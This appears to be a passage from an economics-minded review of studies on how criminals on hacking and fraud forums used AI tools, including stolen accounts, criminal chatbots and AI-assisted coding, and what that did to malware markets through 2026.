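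Most of the offers Halcyon found were for stolen accounts or for access to mainstream models with their safeguards removed. A stolen ChatGPT account cost as little as 10 cents. Growth in this trade suggests that criminals want to use AI, but reselling a stolen account doesn't add a malware product to the market.

Attacks did not rise immediately with the surge in posts. *Ransomware attacks speed up as hackers use AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Halcyon's own count of publicly claimed ransomware attacks fell by 5.7% in the second quarter of 2026, to 1,988. Check Point's count was flat that quarter and rose by about a third in the next, so a delayed effect is possible, but ransomware groups have many other reasons to speed up or slow down.

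### What forum members did with AI before 2026

Hughes and colleagues read online discussions as well as counting them. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from crime forums and chat channels, and searched it for the names of AI products and for words such as "prompt" and "model". They removed threads started before November 2022 and set a cut-off of 10 December 2025, which left 97,895 threads. A single matching post was enough to include a thread, so many of the threads had little to do with AI.

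The researchers chose 3,203 threads for close reading. Of these, 300 were a random sample spread across forums and dates, and another 300 came from topics that a statistical model had identified. A small language model picked the other 2,603 as discussions of AI coding. Two researchers then labelled the themes in the threads, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The language model was unreliable. About a fifth of its picks were irrelevant, and it almost always failed at finer distinctions, such as whether AI had helped someone overcome a problem. Hughes and colleagues also warn that its picks would have been misleading by themselves, because they were mostly long discussions of AI coding, which were rare on the forums as a whole.

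Criminal chatbots attracted plenty of interest, but most of the discussion was speculation and requests for free access. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners using the chatbots successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. When one famous chatbot closed, people claiming to be its developers wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". From early 2024, interest shifted to bypassing the safeguards of mainstream models. This became harder later that year, and forum members complained that most methods stopped working within days.

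Beginners also had an easier option in the many ready-made scripts on forums, which their authors sell at first and give away once they become less effective. A script that mostly works is more useful to someone who can't program than a chatbot whose mistakes they can't recognise. Many beginners also wanted to belong to a community of hackers, which a chatbot couldn't give them. Experienced programmers got more out of AI, but they mainly used it in place of web searches and reference sheets, and mostly for ordinary code.

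AI was more useful in businesses that already depended on automation, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams. Even there, members complained of falling income. Many people were producing the same material, and Google's AI summaries were taking visitors away from spam sites. As production became cheaper, these users worked at a larger scale and earned less per item, much as an entry model would predict.

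### The change in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. The seven extra months added 77,395 threads, at more than four times the earlier monthly average. Some of these may be older threads that the archive gained after the first count.

After coding with Claude became popular on the forums in January, beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. People who could program came to use it routinely, but it didn't make them noticeably richer. In one typical thread about money, members said they supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual work.

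The evidence for this part of the study is weaker than for the first. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended data, 548 of them picked by the language model, and they say this method makes AI coding look more common than it is. The conclusion doesn't depend on those threads alone, because mentions of Claude across the whole data set also rose rapidly in early 2026. But this sample isn't enough to estimate what share of forum members had changed how they worked.

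Many forum members reported that prices for software services were falling and freelance work was becoming scarce. Sophos also found criminals worried that AI would take their paid work writing malware and scripts. These complaints are the clearest evidence so far that AI has lowered a price in this trade, but no price series accompanies them. Some of the lost work was legal, such as building websites.

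Programming has become cheaper, but it is only one of a malware seller's costs. Suppose that hiring a programmer now costs half as much, and that build cost is 23% of fixed costs, the earlier estimate for an original infostealer. Fixed costs then fall by 11.5%, and the markup in the Salop model falls by about 6%. With a hypothetical marginal cost of $50, a $300 subscription would drop to about $285. Even halving programmers' pay could therefore have little noticeable effect on the price of an infostealer such as Vidar.

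Hughes and colleagues don't say how many AI-assisted projects forum members finished but couldn't make money from, and some of these projects may have been legal. They resemble the new phone apps that hardly anyone uses. A would-be malware seller who builds a product but can't make money from it may never appear in a count of products, so attempts to enter the market could be rising much faster than the number of sellers.

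Scams also increased, mostly fake offers of cheap access to Claude. Cheaper coding didn't help the scammers directly, because they needed no product, but it created the demand they exploited.

### AI on a fraud forum

A second study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), looked at people who commit fraud by examining nine communities on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum. The researchers searched about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 for 32 AI-related expressions and found at least one in 1,102 of them (0.30%). The names of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT came up 109 times.

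Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to about 27 a month afterwards. Sundriyal and colleagues give 29 because they divide by 35 months, but their data cover 38. The hacking community accounted for 62% of all mentions, while the communities for exploiting banks and laundering money had eight mentions between them. AI first came up in those two communities 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

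This fits the evidence from the Zeus leak, when free code seems to have attracted few extra attackers because money mules were scarce. If the hard part of fraud is getting money out of a bank, better software helps only a little. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that their results "only partially corroborate" the view that AI lowers barriers throughout cybercrime.

However, a search for words can't detect AI use that nobody mentions, and a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write letters has no reason to mention it. People may also talk less about AI as they use it more. In the hacking community, posts about AI drew no more replies than other posts, which Sundriyal and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI had become routine there. Hughes and colleagues noticed that discussion of AI-written articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined, perhaps because the methods had started to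 work.

The Dread data also end in January 2026, just as Hughes and colleagues saw AI coding take off. The two studies agree about the earlier period, but the Dread data can't be used to check what Hughes and colleagues found about the later one.

### The missing secondary market

Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, so the archive leaves out invitation-only groups. Some communities may also have moved to Telegram or Discord, and people who have found a profitable use for AI have good reason to keep quiet. A survey of open forums would probably have missed VoidLink, for example.

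Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods rarely stay private. When something works, forum members soon start selling tools, guides and help with using it. Anyone who could show large gains from AI would also win admiration. Up to the end of 2025, the researchers found hardly any such trade. They saw no market for AI services to run botnets or booters, and no community exchanging instructions for writing malware the way hobbyists exchange instructions for making AI images and music.

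This argument works well for methods that remain effective when many people have them, such as a way to automate customer support. It is weaker for evasion, because a new disguise loses its value as it spreads, so the person who found it may earn more by not sharing it.

Ordinary AI products could also make a criminal secondary market unnecessary. When forum members asked for bots that could browse online shops like a person, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. The same may be true of coding. If an ordinary subscription or a stolen account is good enough, nobody needs to buy a criminal version, and the absence of a market is not evidence that AI is useless.

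Parts of a secondary market appeared in 2026. Hughes and colleagues saw growing demand for AI-related skills and services. Sophos observed more offers to hire or work with AI specialists, including advertisements from people known for recruiting programmers. Rapid7 and Halcyon both describe a busy trade in stolen AI accounts. By Hughes and colleagues' test, some criminals now find AI worth paying for. But they are buying access and expertise, and we can't tell from those purchases whether the resulting malware finds customers.

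### Whose barrier is falling

Security companies are much more confident than the academics that AI is making cybercrime easier to enter. Ciancaglini and Sancho write that the barrier to entry has collapsed, and Rapid7 also says that AI lowers skill barriers. ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* argues that inexperienced groups can now run larger campaigns. Help Net Security's *DIG AI*, about a darknet chatbot, makes a similar claim about criminal chatbots in general. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* is more cautious and calls adoption "widespread but uneven". On the academic side, Ben Collier, who co-wrote the CrimeBB study, told industry "don't panic yet" in a University of Edinburgh statement from May 2026.

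Both sides have leanings, since security companies sell protection against these threats, and Hughes and colleagues call their own work a critical paper and are openly sceptical of the AI industry. They are also partly talking about different barriers. Muncaster reports Halcyon's claim that the financial barrier is "virtually zero", which is true of getting a tool. The forum studies are about whether people can profit from using it.

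Beginners who want to attack someone could already use a cracked infostealer or join a team of traffers for free, so AI removes little of the difficulty they still face. Someone who wants to sell malware can't rely on these free options, because customers won't pay for a script that everyone has. The British ransomware seller whom Anthropic banned in 2025 apparently couldn't write the encryption unaided, yet had a product to advertise. AI may therefore lower the skill barrier more for sellers than for attackers, even if Hughes and colleagues are right about most beginners. The unsold projects of 2026 suggest that such sellers may still struggle to attract customers.

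AI could also bring in sellers who can program without it. From mid-2025, forum members grew more worried about losing their legal programming jobs. Hughes and colleagues think that layoffs and a weak job market could push skilled developers into crime, and that this may be AI's most important effect on the trade. Such developers would already know how to maintain software and correct a model's mistakes, so their products should last longer than a beginner's. This is still a forecast, and no one has counted how many developers have turned to crime for this reason.
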